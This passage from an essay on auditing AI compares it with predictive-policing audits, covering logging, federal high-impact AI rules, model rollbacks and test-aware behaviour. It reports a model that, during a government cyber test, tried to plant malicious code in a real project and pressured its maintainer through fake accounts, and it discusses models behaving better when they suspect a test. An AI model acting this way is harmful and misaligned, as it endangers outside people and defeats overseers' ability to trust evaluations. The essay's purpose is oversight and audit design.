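- *The output:* the summary, with a time stamp, and any action the model took itself, such as sending an email.
- *The human decision:* whether the officer opened the file, edited the summary or relied on it as it stood.
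- *The result:* the refusal, any appeal, and how the appeal ended.

All five records need a shared case number. Chicago police kept most of the corresponding records for gunshot alerts, but officers usually entered only half of the number that linked a stop to an alert.

The auditor also needs cases where nothing went wrong, and cases that officers handled without the model. Suppose 50 of 1,000 claims with AI summaries end in a wrongful refusal, while officers who read the whole file wrongly refuse 80 of 1,000 similar claims. The model may be helping, but an auditor who saw only the 50 refusals could conclude that it was doing harm. An agency can get this comparison with little extra work by choosing at random which claims get a summary during the first few months.

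Different organisations usually hold different parts of the records. The developer has the prompts and answers, while the benefits office has the decisions and appeals. PredPol and its police customers were in the same position. The contract is therefore the natural place to require matching case numbers and set how long each side keeps its logs.

*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines auditability as the capacity for independent assessment, and distinguishes it from explainability, which means making a system's reasoning understandable to people. An auditor with good logs can detect that a system is harming people even if the auditor doesn't understand how it works. Verma, Padh and Thelisson report that many developers consider documentation slow and optional because the industry moves fast. Companies rarely share the results of internal audits with outsiders.

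Full chatbot logs create a privacy risk that patrol records don't. People tell chatbots about their health, debts and marriages, so a complete log could harm them if a hacker or a government obtained it. For ordinary conversations, it may be better to keep logs briefly and let auditors study samples with names removed. The case for keeping logs longer is stronger when an official uses the output to make a decision about someone, because the agency would have to keep a record of that decision anyway.

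### The US rules for high-impact federal AI

The US government has adopted some of these ideas for its own agencies. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget, which sets rules for them, issued memorandum M-25-21. It defines an AI use as *high-impact* when the output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its likely impact, monitor it, train the staff who operate it and provide for human oversight. They must also consider feedback from users and the public and offer people a way to appeal.

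Existing systems had to comply by 3 April 2026, and an agency that can't comply is supposed to stop using the system. But the agency's chief AI officer can waive one or more requirements for a particular use. The officer must first find in writing that meeting the requirement would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical work. The agency must report the waiver to the budget office and publish a summary with the reasons. Limited pilot programmes can also be exempt.

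These rules would have addressed several faults that auditors found in police departments. Chicago gave officers little training on its scores, and people on the lists in Los Angeles and Pasco County had no way to appeal. However, M-25-21 doesn't apply to local police. It also relies on agencies to classify their own systems, so an agency can avoid most of the duties by deciding that a person's judgement, not the software, is the principal basis for a decision. Agencies must monitor performance, but the memo doesn't require a log that links each output to what officials did next.

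In the Department of Homeland Security's inventory of its AI systems, published in January 2026, Immigration and Customs Enforcement listed Mobile Fortify, a facial recognition phone app, as high-impact and already deployed. Agents were using it to identify people in the street, but the agency was still developing its monitoring and hadn't finished the impact assessment. This doesn't prove a breach, because the compliance deadline was more than two months away. Anyone checking whether an agency met the deadline has to rely mainly on the agency's own reports.

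### Who can order a change

The Los Angeles police chief could end the use of PredPol with a memo, but the department soon had a similar way of choosing patrol areas. For a commercial AI model, the power to make changes is divided among more people.

The developer has the most power to change or withdraw a model. OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o update without being ordered to, and could restore the old version for everyone at once. According to Cotra, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported in 2026 that they had slowed some of their training to improve safety after a wave of incidents. A business customer can stop using a model, or often stay with an older version, but can't repair it. Evaluators can publish and complain, which sometimes gets results. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report on automated research didn't adequately support its conclusion, and expected the company to update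 the public version. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model.

A developer can correct a model quickly only where it still runs the model. A business that has fixed its software to one dated version won't get the correction until it switches to a newer one. If the developer has released the model's weights for download, it can't recall the copies. A flaw can then remain in other people's products for years, much as Chicago's risk scores could stay in the files of outside agencies after the police retired them.

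Customers who depend on a system can also resist a correction. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. So many users protested, some because they missed GPT-4o's warmth, that the company restored it for paying customers within days. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, when only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day.

PredPol never had this form of entrenchment. Its customers left because officers found the forecasts useless. The GPT-4o users were attached to the product, and OpenAI had a commercial reason to keep them happy. Their protest suggests that a developer will find it easier to undo a change after five days than after a year, when people have built habits or businesses around it. It doesn't prove that the restored model was harming users, since that model was not the version OpenAI had withdrawn in April.

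Suddenly removing a model can also cause harm. If a hospital uses a model to sort urgent messages and the developer switches it off overnight, some messages may go unread. OpenAI took a day to complete its rollback, partly to avoid introducing new faults. Organisations that rely on a model for important work therefore need a tested fallback, such as an earlier version or a manual procedure. Police departments hardly needed one, because officers could patrol without the software's maps.

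### Models that change and may recognise a test

The Markup could measure PredPol's hit rate, but a general-purpose model has no single hit rate. It may give good advice on tax but bad advice on medicine, or behave well in English but badly in another language. Auditors therefore have to state which use they tested, and a developer can't fairly treat a good result on one use as evidence that the model does well on all of them.

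Models also change often. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year. At that rate, about three updates would come out during an audit as long as the seven-month one in Los Angeles. Similarly, Chicago was already on the fifth version of its list when RAND published an evaluation of the first. Frequent changes make short tests that a company repeats for each version more useful than a single long investigation. Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, has also said that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, according to EconoTimes.

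The biggest difference from predictive policing is that a language model may behave differently when a situation looks like a test. PredPol's formula gave a map square the same score whether or not anyone was checking. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was testing the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, with internet access and without the usual safeguards. The model tried to get malicious code into a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported that no harm resulted.

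In October the institute published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, a study that replayed the scenario. Telling the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test did not make attacks less frequent. When researchers asked the model about such an attack separately, it often described it as harmful, so an auditor who had only asked it about right and wrong would have been badly misled about how it would act.

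Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also mentioned more often that they were being tested. Either they have become safer, or they behave better when they suspect a test, or both. A made-up example shows why the attack rate alone can't settle this. Suppose a model attacks in 40 percent of runs when it takes the situation as real and in 5 percent when it suspects a test:

| Share of runs in which the model suspects a test | Calculation | Measured attack rate |
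|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 40% | 33% |
| 80% | 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 40% | 12% |

The measured rate falls by almost two thirds, although the model is as dangerous as before in situations it believes are real. A model's writing is also an imperfect guide to whether it has noticed a test, so researchers can't simply discard the runs in which it mentions one. This is a strong reason to give auditors access to models' internal activity and to records of real use, where a model has less reason to suspect a test.

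### The case against policing as a guide

A sceptic could reasonably argue that these differences make policing a poor guide to advanced AI. PredPol had no effect until an officer read its map, whereas an AI agent can write code, send messages and act before anyone has reviewed its plan. The worst outcome many AI researchers fear, losing control of a powerful system, has no counterpart in policing. A checklist based on patrol logs won't solve the problems raised by Cotra, who argues that scientists have no settled way to measure this risk and that companies may train their models, perhaps unintentionally, to do well on safety tests without becoming safer.

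The sceptic is right that the technical methods don't carry over. The urn model doesn't describe a chatbot, and hit rates are little help with an event that has never happened. The police evidence also came from years of ordinary use, when auditors could count mistakes and cities could reverse their decisions. If a single failure could be catastrophic, society can't wait to build up that kind of record.

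Many of the failures in policing were organisational, and the organisations that build and test AI can fail in similar ways. OpenAI overrode its expert testers because the approval figures looked good. Anthropic decided which of METR's evidence the public could read. The UK AI Security Institute was running a test with safeguards off and a live internet connection when a model attacked a stranger's project. To understand any of these events, an investigator would have to ask who approved the decision, what they knew at the time and whether anyone could have stopped it. Auditors in Los Angeles and Chicago had to ask the same questions, which don't depend on how the model works.
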